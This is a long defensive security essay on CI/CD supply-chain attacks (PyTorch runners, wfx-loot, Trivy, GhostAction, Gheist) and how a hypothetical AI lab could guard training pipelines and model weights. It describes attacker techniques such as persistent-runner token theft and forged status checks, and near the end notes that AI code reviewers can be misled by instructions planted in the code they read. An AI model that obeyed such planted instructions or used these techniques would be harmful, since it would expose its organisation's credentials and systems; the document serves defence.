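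A permissions boundary could have worked in two ways. If it left out role creation, AWS would have refused the request to create a new role. If it allowed the pipeline to create only roles that carry the same boundary, UNC6426 could have attached the administrator policy, but the new role would still have been confined to what the boundary permits. Either version works only if the pipeline's role cannot edit or remove the boundary. Even then, the intruder could still have done whatever the role already allowed. Google calls the role overly permissive without listing its permissions, so it may have been able to read files or shut down servers without escalation.

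Moving sensitive files to a separate AWS account would have put them out of reach of an administrator in the production account, unless the storage account gave a role there access. Marlow's storage account has to make such an exception for the training role, which must read checkpoints. An administrator of the account that contains the training role can rewrite that role's trust policy, assume the role and read the checkpoints. Marlow would therefore need to keep both the training role and the checkpoint store out of any account where a deployment pipeline can create administrators.

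The alert should raise few false alarms, because few pipelines have a legitimate reason to create an administrator. Google places both the new role's creation and the first file theft on about the third day, but does not say how much time passed between them. Other intruders have moved faster. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes an FBI warning from November 2026 about campaigns that went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. An alert that waits until morning would be too late for them, so it should disable the new role automatically and let a person restore it if the alarm was false.

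Google also recommends a network perimeter around critical data, and claims that one would have blocked the theft even though the intruder had stolen credentials. That seems right only if the intruder's administrator rights would not have extended to the perimeter's settings. A perimeter would not have protected the GitHub repositories that UNC6426 made public.

Of the five, the permissions boundary would have made the most difference here, because it acts at the step where the intruder's access became unlimited and permanent.

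### wfx-loot and access that survives rotation

The November 2026 campaign mentioned earlier automated the move from GitHub into the cloud on a much larger scale. The security company Aikido named it wfx-loot, after the attacker's labels. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains that the attacker used valid stolen tokens to open pull requests and push commits as a developer would, without exploiting a bug in GitHub Actions.

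The counts that circulated in the press measure different stages of the attack:

| Stage | Count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised GitHub accounts | 4,837 | Aikido |
| Repositories probed with a harmless pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received the malicious script | 8,093 | SafeDep, another security company |
| Repositories where the script ran and sent out credentials | At least 1,835 | Aikido |

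TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives Aikido's figures, and *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) gives SafeDep's, which cover only the main branches of public projects. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives a later Aikido count of about 1,970 confirmed runs and more than 66,000 probes. In both Aikido counts, the script ran in about 3 percent of the repositories the attacker probed. The true number is probably higher, because outside researchers cannot see private repositories.

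After each successful probe, the attacker added a shell script of about 1,500 lines to the repository's automation to collect secrets. The attacker then reverted the change and deleted the workflow run with its logs, usually within a minute. Often the only trace left on GitHub is a missing run number. AWS keeps its own record of each exchange, so a company may find better evidence there, unless the attacker gained permission to delete it.

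The script could also exchange a job's identity token for a session on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* (2026) notes that it created lasting access only where the permissions allowed this. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* describes three ways it did so:

- It created long-lived AWS access keys. These are new keys, so a company that replaces only the keys on its own list will leave them working.
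- It rewrote the trust policy of an AWS role to accept any AWS account. Anyone can open an AWS account, so the attacker could take on the role without any of the victim's secrets.
- It added federated credentials to applications in Azure. These are rules that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a stored password.

Rotating every password, key and token the company owns would not undo the last two changes, because they alter the rule about which identities the cloud trusts. The Azure change is somewhat less useful to the attacker, who must still be able to run a workflow in the repository. That may not be much of an obstacle, since accounts hit by October's GhostAction campaign, which also stole secrets through workflows, were about 1,000 times more likely to be affected by wfx-loot.

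Marlow could limit the effect of the AWS change in advance. The resource control policy that blocks GitHub tokens from other organizations could also block any AWS account from outside Marlow. This company-wide limit would apply even if the role's trust policy accepted anyone, but only if no pipeline could edit the limit.

It is unclear how often the attacker succeeded in the cloud, because the published counts cover repositories where the script ran, not cloud accounts that it changed. ConnectWise, a software supplier, faced a similar problem after intruders compromised its cloud backup service. According to Eurasia Review, the company could disable its own connections but could not tell what the intruders had changed in each customer's systems, so customers had to check for themselves.

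### An order of recovery

"Rotate the secrets" combines two actions that belong at different points in a recovery. Revoking the old secrets should happen early, because the intruder may be using them. Issuing new ones should wait, because an altered workflow would send them straight to the intruder, and a surviving administrator role could read them from wherever the company stores them. The following order is an inference from the two cases:

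1. Stop the affected workflows, and copy the logs from GitHub and the cloud to an account that the intruder cannot reach.
2. Revoke the GitHub tokens. These include tokens that GitHub issued to outside apps, which are easy to overlook. StepSecurity traced 173 of the wfx-loot probes to tokens issued to an app from the hosting company Fly.io, though it found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io itself.
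3. Block every cloud role that the workflows could reach, and end its sessions. Revoking a GitHub token does not cancel an AWS session that has already started, so an administrator has to add a rule that denies all sessions issued before a given time.
4. Find and remove whatever the intruder added, including roles, access keys, trust policy changes and federated credentials, in every cloud account that the workflows could reach.
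5. Restore workflow files and build scripts from a version that predates the intrusion.
6. Issue new secrets.
7. Try the old routes, for example by attempting to take on a role from an outside account, and reopen the pipeline only once they fail.

The fourth step is likely to take longest. Some of the federated credentials in wfx-loot have names that start with `wfx-ci-`, but searching for known names will miss any that researchers haven't seen. Comparing the current settings with a saved copy of the intended ones is more reliable, and a company without one will have to review every role by hand.

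Blocking the attacker's known network addresses is a poor substitute for any of this. StepSecurity found that within two days of the campaign's start, new copies of the script sent stolen data only to the messaging service Telegram. An egress control that permits only approved destinations would have stopped both versions, as long as Telegram was not approved.

### If the storage had held checkpoints

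No source reports that anyone took model weights in either case. Google says that UNC6426 copied files from storage, but doesn't say what the files contained or how large they were. The wfx-loot script searched for access tokens to Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, so it could have exposed any private models a victim kept there.

If the store had held checkpoints, the company could have carried out every step of the recovery correctly and the attacker would still have had the copied weights. Each copy would have taken 27 minutes, so containing the breach an hour after the first download began would have been too late.

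The order of recovery would change too, because Marlow should block all reads from the checkpoint store before it investigates anything. It can leave writes open so that the training run keeps saving its progress. The run reads a checkpoint only after a failure, which would happen about once every three hours at the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run. Marlow would have some time to check whether the training role is safe before the block held up the run. The block has to be in an account where the intruder is not an administrator, or the intruder can lift it. Encryption would not help much if an intruder with administrator access could also use the decryption key.

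An attacker who wanted only the weights might also have gone undetected for more than three days. Such an attacker would have no reason to shut down production systems or publish the company's repositories, as UNC6426 did. Both actions tend to be noticed, although Google does not say what alerted the company.

An intruder who wanted to do damage could have deleted the checkpoints instead, destroying weeks of training. A backup in a separate account protects against that, but it is one more copy of the weights to guard.

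## PyTorch's build machines: what a persistent runner exposes

The attackers in the Nx and wfx-loot cases used stolen tokens to get into their victims' pipelines. In August 2023, the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski got into PyTorch's pipeline after correcting a typo. PyTorch is an open-source library that Meta and many other developers use to write training programs. A tampered release could reach Marlow's checkpoints inside the training image, as described earlier.

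The pair reported the weakness to Meta's bug bounty program, and Stawinski's account appeared on January 11, 2024, according to Wiz (2024). PyTorch has since changed its rules, but its written policy still allows some machines to run one job after another, a practice that made the attack possible.

### Why PyTorch runs its own machines

GitHub offers two kinds of runner. A GitHub-hosted runner is a new virtual machine that GitHub destroys when the job ends. A self-hosted runner is a machine that the project supplies, with GitHub's runner program installed.

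PyTorch can test much of its code only on specialized hardware such as GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training. The Apache Software Foundation's *Self-hosted runners* lists other reasons for a project to supply its own machines, including more memory and software available only on a local network. A lab like Marlow would also need to reach private datasets and internal libraries. A machine can also start a job sooner if it still has the compiled code and container images cached from the last one.

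A self-hosted runner is persistent by default, meaning it runs multiple jobs without being reset between them. The alternative is a single-use, or ephemeral, runner, which does one job before the project destroys it.

PyTorch replaced many of its single-use build machines with persistent ones. Uriegas's *[skip-ci] .github*, a change to the project's settings, made the GPU machines persistent because PyTorch was running short of capacity, even though this meant using "unclean" machines. Uriegas's *ci* did the same for a group of Linux machines, to reduce the number of requests to AWS and GitHub that were holding up the queue. The Windows machines followed because they were expensive to start and stop. The note on that change, PyTorch's *Migrate jobs from windows.4xlarge windows.4xlarge.nonephemeral instances*, mentions broken jobs and full disks as possible effects, but an intruder who stays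 on the machine is a more serious one.

### How an outsider reached the machines

Anyone can copy a public repository on GitHub, edit the copy (known as a fork) and propose the edit in a pull request. Many projects test proposed code automatically, so a stranger's code runs on the project's runners. Khan (2023), in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, explains three default settings that made this dangerous:

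- GitHub reads the workflow file from the pull request itself. An outsider can therefore rewrite the file, including the line that selects a runner.
- Any workflow in a repository can use any self-hosted runner attached to that repository.
- A maintainer has to approve the run only if the author has never contributed to the project before.

Khan and Stawinski submitted a fix for a typo in PyTorch's documentation. Once PyTorch merged it, they counted as contributors and no longer needed approval to run workflows. They then opened a draft pull request, which does not notify the maintainers, containing a workflow that ran their script on three of PyTorch's self-hosted machines.

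The script installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program and connected it to a private GitHub organization that the researchers controlled, which let them send commands to PyTorch's machines at any time. They chose GitHub's program because security software would recognize it and firewalls already allowed its traffic. Nearly every runner needs to reach GitHub, and an egress control that permits this would not have stopped them.

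### From one machine to the project's credentials

The job that ran the script had no useful credentials, because GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. But the machine was persistent, so the researchers waited for a later job that had some.

A job normally downloads the project's code using a token that GitHub issues for that job. The download step saved the token in a settings file on the machine, where the researchers read it. Several of PyTorch's workflows had tokens that could write to the repository.

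Each token expired when its job ended, but PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, so the researchers could copy another token from a later job. Control of a persistent runner therefore gives an attacker standing access, even if every credential that passes through it is short-lived.

The researchers used the tokens to delete the logs of their own runs and to add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release. The title change was harmless, but it proved they could have offered users a malicious file to download.

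The researchers also got credentials that never passed through the machines they controlled. One weekly workflow ran on a GitHub-hosted runner and used two personal access tokens belonging to bot accounts. The token the researchers had already stolen could not edit workflow files, but it could create a branch and start a workflow. The weekly workflow called a script stored elsewhere in the repository, so they altered that script on a new branch to print the two tokens to the log in encrypted form, then started the workflow there.

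The two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, with administrator rights over several. Khan and Stawinski used a similar attack to get AWS keys that allowed them to upload PyTorch releases to Amazon's storage. They also believed they could have bypassed the rule requiring a second account's approval and added code to PyTorch's main branch, by proposing a change from one bot account and approving it from another. They did not try this, but earlier pull requests suggested it would work.

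OIDC federation would not have solved the problem. An intruder on a persistent runner can copy the address and bearer token that GitHub places in a later job's environment and use them to request an identity token. None of the four conditions in Marlow's trust policy checks which machine the job runs on, so AWS would accept that token.

### How PyTorch responded

Meta told the researchers in October 2023 that it considered the issue mitigated. They disagreed, and after further correspondence Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10 percent for the delay. There had been an earlier warning that year, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on one of PyTorch's machines and received $10,000.

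Stawinski's preferred fix was to require approval for every outside contributor's run, which is a single setting. PyTorch chose a combination of other controls and later wrote them down in *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. The rules below come from PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the edition that accompanies version 2.6.0:

| What the researchers did | PyTorch's rule |
|---|---|
| Ran code from a pull request without approval | Someone must approve runs for contributors who are not members of the project |
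| Waited on a persistent machine for a later job's credentials | Some test machines remain persistent, but the project does not rely on GitHub's repository secrets; merges and release builds use single-use machines |
| Altered a release on GitHub | No program files on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write permission can overwrite them |
| Stole keys that could upload releases | The credentials for publishing to the main download sites are never stored in GitHub, so publishing takes an extra manual step |

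Under the policy, PyTorch assumes that an intruder may get onto a test machine and tries to leave little there to find. That seems sensible for a project that has to test thousands of strangers' changes on expensive hardware. One weak point is that PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write permission to keep the number of approvals down. PyTorch's *Handle GitHub CI secrets in Nova jobs* notes that a pull request from a branch inside the main repository, unlike one from a fork, has full access to repository secrets. Someone who stole a regular contributor's token would start with more access than Khan and Stawinski did, so PyTorch has to keep to its rule against relying on those secrets.

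PyTorch's pipeline moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups*. By May 2026 the project had a guide, *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC*, for moving jobs from AWS virtual machines to containers on a cluster. The guide does not specify whether each new runner handles only one job. Even in a container, a job can share a machine with whatever an earlier job left behind.

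### What a fresh machine costs and what it prevents

Suppose a new machine takes six minutes to start and download its container image. Those six minutes are 23 percent of the total time for a 20-minute test (6 ÷ 26), but only about 5 percent for a two-hour build (6 ÷ 126). A project that runs thousands of short GPU tests a week would notice the added time. Marlow's launch job runs a few times a day at most, so the delay is negligible.

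The jobs with the most valuable credentials are therefore often the easiest to move to single-use machines. PyTorch's policy divides jobs in roughly this way. Other machine-learning projects have made the same move. For example, *ci* (yongwww, 2026) switched the release jobs of FlashInfer, a library for running language models on GPUs, from always-on AWS machines to single-use ones.

Using a fresh machine for each job stops one job from spying on the next, but it doesn't protect the credentials of the job that contains the malicious code. The machine also has to start from a clean image, and Khan's earlier research, in 2023, showed how someone might tamper with that image. He used the same typo trick on the repository where GitHub keeps the source code for its hosted runners' images, and kept control of one of GitHub's own build machines for five days. GitHub paid him $20,000. He could have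 merged code into the main branch, and he thinks it would probably have reached the hosted runners unnoticed. He did not try, so only GitHub knows whether another check would have caught it.

Shared caches can also carry an altered file from one fresh machine to the next. PyTorch therefore forbids shared caches in release builds, even though the builds are much slower without them.

### Trusted triggers and untrusted code

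GitHub decides whether a job receives secrets mainly by looking at the event that started it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* compares the main events:

| Event | Who can cause it | Secrets | Job's GitHub token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | Someone with write permission | Yes | Usually read and write |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | No | Read only |
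| `workflow_run` | Another workflow, when someone requests it or it finishes | Yes | Read and write |

As the first two rows show, GitHub withholds secrets from a stranger's code because that code could send them anywhere. It lets code from people with write permission use them, since those people could probably get at the secrets anyway.

Projects make mistakes with the case in the third row. A `workflow_run` job can access secrets even if the workflow that triggered it could not. This is useful for posting test results, but if the second job runs a program that the first one built from a stranger's code, the stranger can get the secrets. GitHub's `pull_request_target` event creates a similar risk because it lets a pull request from a fork start a job with the main repository's privileges. The Nx attackers got their first token by exploiting a workflow that a pull request could trigger.

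A lab should therefore check what code a job will run, as well as which event starts it. A job that runs code no trusted person has reviewed should have no secrets and should not share a machine with jobs that have them. PyTorch withheld secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, but the researchers succeeded because those jobs shared machines with jobs that had secrets.

The nonprofit OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises against ever attaching self-hosted runners to a public repository. For projects that do so anyway, it recommends using single-use runners and requiring approval for workflow runs from all outside contributors. Approval alone is less reliable because a maintainer who approves dozens of runs a day may miss one altered line in a workflow file.

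### Pinning: a tag can move, a full hash cannot

Outside code also gets into trusted jobs through actions, the ready-made components that workflows call. A workflow can refer to an action in two ways:

- By tag, as in `issues-helper@v3`. A tag is a label for a commit, which is a saved version of the code. Anyone who can write to the action's repository can usually move the label to a different commit.
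- By full commit hash, a string of 40 characters. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, calculates the hash from the commit's contents, so altered code has a different hash.

Using the full hash is called pinning. On May 18, 2026, an attacker showed why it matters by redirecting every tag of two popular actions. Sharma (2026), in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised*, found that the attacker created malicious commits for all 53 tags of `issues-helper` in 3 minutes and 16 seconds. About 17 minutes later, the attacker did the same for the 15 tags of `maintain-one-comment` in 39 seconds. Each commit message imitated the maintainer's style.

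Any workflow that called the actions by tag ran the new code the next time it started, even if nobody had edited the workflow. The code searched the memory of the runner program, where GitHub keeps a job's decrypted secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. Single-use machines offered no protection, because the code stole the secrets during the job that was using them. Only workflows that pinned the actions to the full hash of a good commit were unaffected.

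When a workflow is pinned to a commit hash, someone has to check that the hash is the right one. The attacker used what The Hacker News (2026) calls imposter commits, which exist only in the attacker's own copy of the repository. GitHub can display such a commit under the original project's name, though with a warning that it belongs to no branch. An engineer who copies a hash from a helpful-looking pull request could therefore pin a workflow to malicious code.

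Pinning also covers only the action itself, so if the action downloads the latest version of another program when it runs, that program can still change. A pinned action gets no security fixes until someone updates the hash, so a lab that pins everything needs to set aside time to review updates.

### Trivy: access that outlasted a rotation

Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws, runs in many companies' pipelines. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from the company behind Trivy, sets out how an attacker turned it against its users:

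| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | The attacker exploits a misconfigured workflow and extracts a privileged token |
| March 1 | The Trivy team discloses the theft and replaces its credentials, but misses some |
| March 19 | The attacker moves 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub action and publishes a malicious release of Trivy |
| March 22 | The attacker, who has regained access, publishes more malicious images and makes internal Aqua repositories public |

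(The security company Socket lists 75 tags, and Aqua also uses its list.) The altered action stole secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

The attacker kept access for 18 days after the first rotation. Aqua attributes this to credentials that were still valid. According to the vulnerability record reproduced by Mondoo, the team may have taken a few days to replace everything, and the attacker may have used an old token to steal the new secrets as they arrived. Either explanation supports the recovery order given earlier, in which a company revokes every old credential before issuing any new ones.

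One tag, 0.35.0, was not poisoned. Aqua attributes this in one place to a GitHub feature that makes releases immutable, and in another to the tag already pointing to the code the attacker was using as a base. A lab should not rely on the feature, because GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua recommends pinning to full hashes.

Aqua says its commercial products were not affected. It builds them outside GitHub, with separate machines, secrets and signing systems, and reviews Trivy's code before adopting it. This is the company's own assessment, and internal repositories were exposed on March 22, so the attacker did get beyond the open-source project. Still, the malicious release never entered the commercial build, which is some evidence that separate pipelines work.

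### OpenAI's signing workflow

OpenAI, a frontier developer, had a similar problem less than two weeks later. On March 31, 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that a GitHub Actions workflow downloaded and ran the malicious version. The workflow signed OpenAI's macOS applications, including the desktop version of ChatGPT, and had access to the certificate that proves they are genuine. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made malware look like OpenAI's software.

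OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not get the certificate, based partly on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It replaced the certificate anyway. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or compromised its intellectual property. The incident involved application signing, so it gives no direct evidence about how OpenAI protects its weights.

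OpenAI identified two causes. The workflow referred to an action by a tag that could move, and it had no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age makes the pipeline wait before it installs a newly published version, so others have time to discover if it is malicious. The malicious Trivy release was available for about 3 hours and 20 minutes, so a one-day wait would have avoided it. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so a lab would need a way to make exceptions.

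The order of steps seems to have helped OpenAI, but a lab can get more reliable protection by splitting the work into two jobs, as suggested earlier for Marlow's build. This would keep a malicious package away from the certificate, provided the signing job runs on a fresh machine.

### Three sets of runners for Marlow

Suppose Marlow also publishes its data-loading library as open source and accepts pull requests from strangers. If those pull requests ran on the same persistent machines as its launch jobs, a stranger could correct a typo, wait on a machine and use the next launch job's credentials to start a run under the training role. The cases above suggest three separate sets of runners:

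| | Public builds | Internal builds | Launch jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Pull requests from anyone | Branches from Marlow's engineers | The security team's `launch.yml`, with every action pinned |
| Machines | GitHub-hosted, or single-use GPU machines in their own AWS account | Marlow's GPU machines, single-use where it can afford them | Single-use, and reserved for launch jobs |
| Cloud identity | None | A role that can read internal libraries and test data | The launching role |
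| Network | The internet, with no route to Marlow's systems | Internal libraries and an approved copy of outside packages | GitHub, AWS's token service and the cluster's scheduler |
| Shared cache | Its own | Its own | None |

The job that publishes training images needs its own machines, as the launch job does, and the publishing role. The job that builds those images should run with the internal builds, but always on a fresh machine with an empty cache. Otherwise, someone who has taken over a test machine could alter the image before Marlow publishes it.

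Marlow has to enforce the separation outside the workflow file. Khan and Stawinski chose PyTorch's machines by editing one line in such a file, so a label such as "launch only" does not keep anyone out. GitHub lets an administrator put runners in groups and restrict a group to particular workflows, although Khan says these restrictions are hard to configure. Marlow should also check whether its machines have their own cloud roles, because any program on such a machine can usually use the machine's role, whichever job started it.

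Internal tests should not need real weights, because a small model with random weights is enough to check that the training program loads data and saves checkpoints correctly. If a test requires a real checkpoint, it should run in the research environment under a researcher's identity, so the build machines never need permission to read the store.

A thief with an engineer's token could still push a branch and run code on an internal build machine. That would expose internal libraries and perhaps other engineers' unfinished work, but not the launching role or a checkpoint. To get further, the thief would have to get a change into the approved code. Separate runners do not protect against a malicious library in an approved image.

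Maintaining three sets of machines is a burden for a small lab. Marlow could start with the publishing and launch jobs, which are few and short, and leave the GPU tests on persistent machines for now, as long as those machines hold no credentials that lead to the weights.

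## GitHub's approval gates and the GhostAction campaign

Marlow's launch jobs now have their own machines, but no one has to approve a job before it starts. A thief with a token that can trigger workflows could start a training run using the security team's own workflow file. With an approval gate, GitHub holds the job until a reviewer approves it, and the job has no credentials while it waits.

### How a gate withholds a credential

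The trust policy for Marlow's launching role already requires a job to use the `launch` environment. To turn that environment into a gate, an administrator of the `trainer` repository adds a list of required reviewers to its settings. A launch then goes as follows:

1. An engineer starts the launch workflow. Because its job names the `launch` environment, GitHub holds the job and does not assign it a runner.
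2. GitHub notifies the reviewers. One approval is enough, even if the list contains several people or teams.
3. After the approval, GitHub sends the job to a runner and gives it any secrets stored in the environment.
4. The job requests an identity token, whose subject ends in `environment:launch`, and exchanges it for the launching role.

A thief could write a workflow that leaves out the environment. The job would start immediately, but its token would have the wrong subject and AWS would refuse the exchange. Similarly, GitHub gives an environment's stored secrets only to jobs that name that environment. A gate does not protect secrets stored for the whole repository, including any old copy of a key that Marlow leaves in the repository's general settings after adding the gate.

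An environment without protection rules doesn't stop a job from reading its secrets either. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) describe in *Gheist* a campaign that used stolen tokens to add a workflow to every repository the tokens could access. If a repository had environments, the workflow referenced each one in turn and printed its secrets to the log. A required reviewer rule would have paused those jobs until someone approved them.

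The researchers also found that the victims' own workflows had run on the attacker's branches and assumed AWS roles. Marlow's trust policy accepts only jobs from the main branch, so it would refuse these.

### Approving one's own change

A reviewer can approve a job they started unless an administrator forbids it. Marlow should forbid it, because otherwise a thief who takes over one reviewer's account can both request and approve a launch.

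The environment gate covers a single run. Branch protection, a set of rules for changing a branch, covers the code that the run will use. On Marlow's main branch, the rules block direct pushes and require a pull request with an approval from someone other than its author. Two further settings close common gaps:

- GitHub can discard an approval when someone adds new commits to the pull request. Without this, an attacker could get approval for a corrected typo and then add something worse. GitHub (2021) followed the same principle when it introduced approval for first-time contributors' workflows, where each approval covered only the current commit.
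- GitHub can require approval from a named team for particular files. Marlow's security team should have to approve any change to `launch.yml` or `publish.yml`.

Both controls are necessary because someone could approve a run that contains bad code, or run reviewed code at the wrong time or for the wrong purpose.

### Who can edit the rules

A thief with administrator rights to `trainer` could remove the reviewers from the `launch` environment, start a run and put the reviewers back. AWS couldn't detect this from the identity token, which contains the environment's name but no record of an approval. Deleting the environment would also bypass the review, because GitHub creates a new one without rules when a job names an environment that doesn't exist.

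Marlow therefore needs very few administrators on that repository, and an alert whenever someone changes a rule. It could also store its GitHub settings as code and let a pipeline apply them after a second person approves. But that pipeline would need administrator rights, which would make it as dangerous as the CloudFormation role in the Nx case.

In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a policy that lets enterprise administrators list who may trigger workflows and which events may start them. Until then, anyone who could edit a workflow file could decide when it ran. With the new policy, Marlow could allow only a few engineers to trigger launches, and someone who administers only the `trainer` repository could not undo this. A thief using one of those engineers' accounts would still pass the check, so the policy can't replace the reviewer's approval.

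### What approval did against GhostAction

GhostAction is a campaign that steals secrets by adding malicious workflows to GitHub repositories. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked secrets, discovered it in September 2025 and counted 817 compromised repositories and 3,325 stolen secrets. The attackers needed workflows because GitHub does not let anyone read a stored secret back from its settings. An attacker with a token therefore has to get a job to run, and an approval gate can block that job.

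When the campaign returned in August 2026, it faced a safeguard that GitHub had introduced on July 28. GitHub (2026) automatically holds workflow runs in public repositories if it identifies the runs as potentially malicious. A collaborator with write access must approve a held run through a signed-in web session, so a stolen token alone is not enough to release it. An environment gate instead holds every job that names the environment, whether or not the job looks suspicious.

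GitGuardian's study of the August and September wave examined 3,669 workflow runs in 605 repositories:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs examined |
|---|---|---|
| Did not execute | 3,170 | 86.4% |
| Executed | 499 | 13.6% |
| Executed and completed | 336 | 9.2% |

GitGuardian confirmed the theft of 26 secrets. ENTER.CO's Spanish-language news report *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI* says that they came from 13 repositories and that GitGuardian credits GitHub's approval controls with stopping most of the attempts. GitGuardian probably means the July hold, although environment rules may also have stopped some runs.

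The figures can't show how many of the 3,170 runs would have executed if approval had not been required, because there is no comparison group. Some repositories may have had GitHub Actions switched off, and GitHub may have suspended some of the stolen accounts before their workflows could start. The count of stolen secrets is also uncertain, because some of the 336 completed runs may have requested secrets that no longer existed, while others may have stolen secrets without leaving proof.

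The 2025 campaign is a weak baseline for the one a year later. The attackers took about four secrets per repository in 2025, compared with 26 secrets from 605 repositories a year later. But these were not the same repositories, owners may have removed secrets after the first campaign, and GitGuardian may not have counted thefts the same way both times.

Gheist provides a better comparison because it attacked public and private repositories during the same weeks, and the hold covers only the public ones. Every public run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval, while runs in private repositories went ahead. They give no success rate for private repositories, which may also differ from public ones in other ways. Still, the hold is the most likely reason for such a clear difference.

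Marlow's `trainer` repository is private, as a frontier developer's training code usually is, so the control that seems to have worked against GhostAction does not cover it. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) notes that the control doesn't cover GitHub Enterprise Server either. Marlow therefore has to set up its own gates. Egress controls would not be a substitute, because Gheist printed the secrets to GitHub's own logs and downloaded them from there, without contacting an outside server.

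### Why blocked workflows still mattered

By October 5, 2026, owners had cleaned only 124 of the 772 affected repositories, according to ENTER.CO. A malicious workflow stays in the repository after GitHub blocks it, and an ordinary commit by the owner may trigger it again. It will then wait for approval under a name such as "security audit", and a busy maintainer might approve it.

Attackers can also reuse planted workflow files. In 92 cases, the GhostAction attackers pointed a workflow they had planted in 2025 at a new server. Help Net Security reports that the wfx-loot attacker added code to GhostAction's workflow files in more than 100 repositories, though the two campaigns are probably the work of different groups.

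A held run is also evidence that someone has a working credential for the repository, and rejecting the run does not revoke it. GitGuardian warns that stolen GitHub credentials circulate among several groups, and McCarthy and Ramati found several campaigns using the same accounts. Marlow should treat a suspicious held run as a security incident and find the token that created it.

### The October wave

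The largest wave came on October 8 and 9. ENTER.CO reports that attackers reached the repositories of about 3,000 users and organizations and tried to extract 3,174 secrets. Nobody has published how many they obtained.

At least some of the workflows ran, even though the hold had been in force since July. Socket confirmed that the malicious workflow had executed in affected repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. GitHub began to block it on October 9, and GitGuardian says the waves of October 10 and 12 extracted nothing. The workflows may have run because GitHub's detection missed the new version at first. An environment gate would not have depended on detection, but it would have helped only repositories whose owners had set one up.

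The October version also searched each repository's full history for keys that developers had committed and later deleted. Approval gates don't protect those keys, because anyone who can read the repository can download and search its history without running a workflow. The only remedy is to revoke the keys.

One victim was a project owned by Uber, which the attackers reached through the account of its original author, who still had write access. The malicious file was on the project's default branch. StepSecurity sells a rule that stops a workflow modified on any other branch from using secrets until someone approves it. As described, the rule would not cover a file committed straight to the default branch, though the company says it would have prevented GhostAction's thefts outright. Branch protection could have kept the file off the default branch, provided the author's account was not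 exempt.

### How gates fail

An approval from a second account may not come from a second person. Khan and Stawinski believed they could propose a change to PyTorch from one bot account and approve it from another. GitHub also has a setting that lets workflows approve pull requests. AI reviewers are also vulnerable to instructions that an attacker puts in the code they read. Marlow can use bots to find problems, but it shouldn't count their approvals toward the required number.

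A status check is a pass or fail result that a program attaches to a commit, and branch protection can require a pass before a merge. The wfx-loot script forged passing checks to get past this requirement. GitHub can require a check to come from a specific app, which makes forgery harder.

By default, GitHub lets administrators bypass an environment's rules. This helps when a release is urgent and no reviewer is available, but a thief with an administrator's account can use the bypass too. Marlow can probably do without it for launches, since a new training run can wait for a reviewer. Stopping a run or revoking a credential is more urgent, so one person on call should be able to do either alone.

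Approval gates probably fail most often because reviewers approve requests out of habit. A reviewer who has approved 500 harmless requests will expect the next one to be harmless, and the attackers rely on this. GhostAction's commit messages included "Add security audit workflow", which sounds like something a maintainer should approve. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that repository owners still have to decide who reviews a held run and what evidence they need.

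Before approving a launch, Marlow's reviewer should see who requested it, which commit the image came from, what has changed since the last launch, and where the run will write its checkpoints. The request should identify the image by its hash rather than a tag, because someone could point the tag at a different image after the approval.

Approval can also apply to a pipeline's output. GitHub, which owns npm, introduced staged publishing for npm in May 2026. A new package version waits until someone approves it with a second authentication factor, so a stolen publishing credential is not enough to release it. The feature is optional, and it offers little protection if a maintainer approves every version without checking it.

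### When AI writes most of the code

Reviewers now have far more code to read. Anthropic, a frontier developer, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the code. He and colleagues express the worry about review in the title of a July 2026 work, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

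Suppose Marlow's engineers each merge two changes a day, a proper review takes 20 minutes, and the reviews are shared evenly. Each engineer then spends 40 minutes a day on reviews. If AI agents raise the number to ten changes per engineer, proper reviews would take each engineer 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If the engineers still spend only 40 minutes, each change gets four minutes of review.

Agents can also let one person act as both author and reviewer. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the engineer who gave it the task may be able to approve the change, and GitHub would record two accounts. A thief in control of that engineer's laptop could instruct the agent and then approve its work. Marlow's rules should treat the engineer as the author and require approval from someone else.

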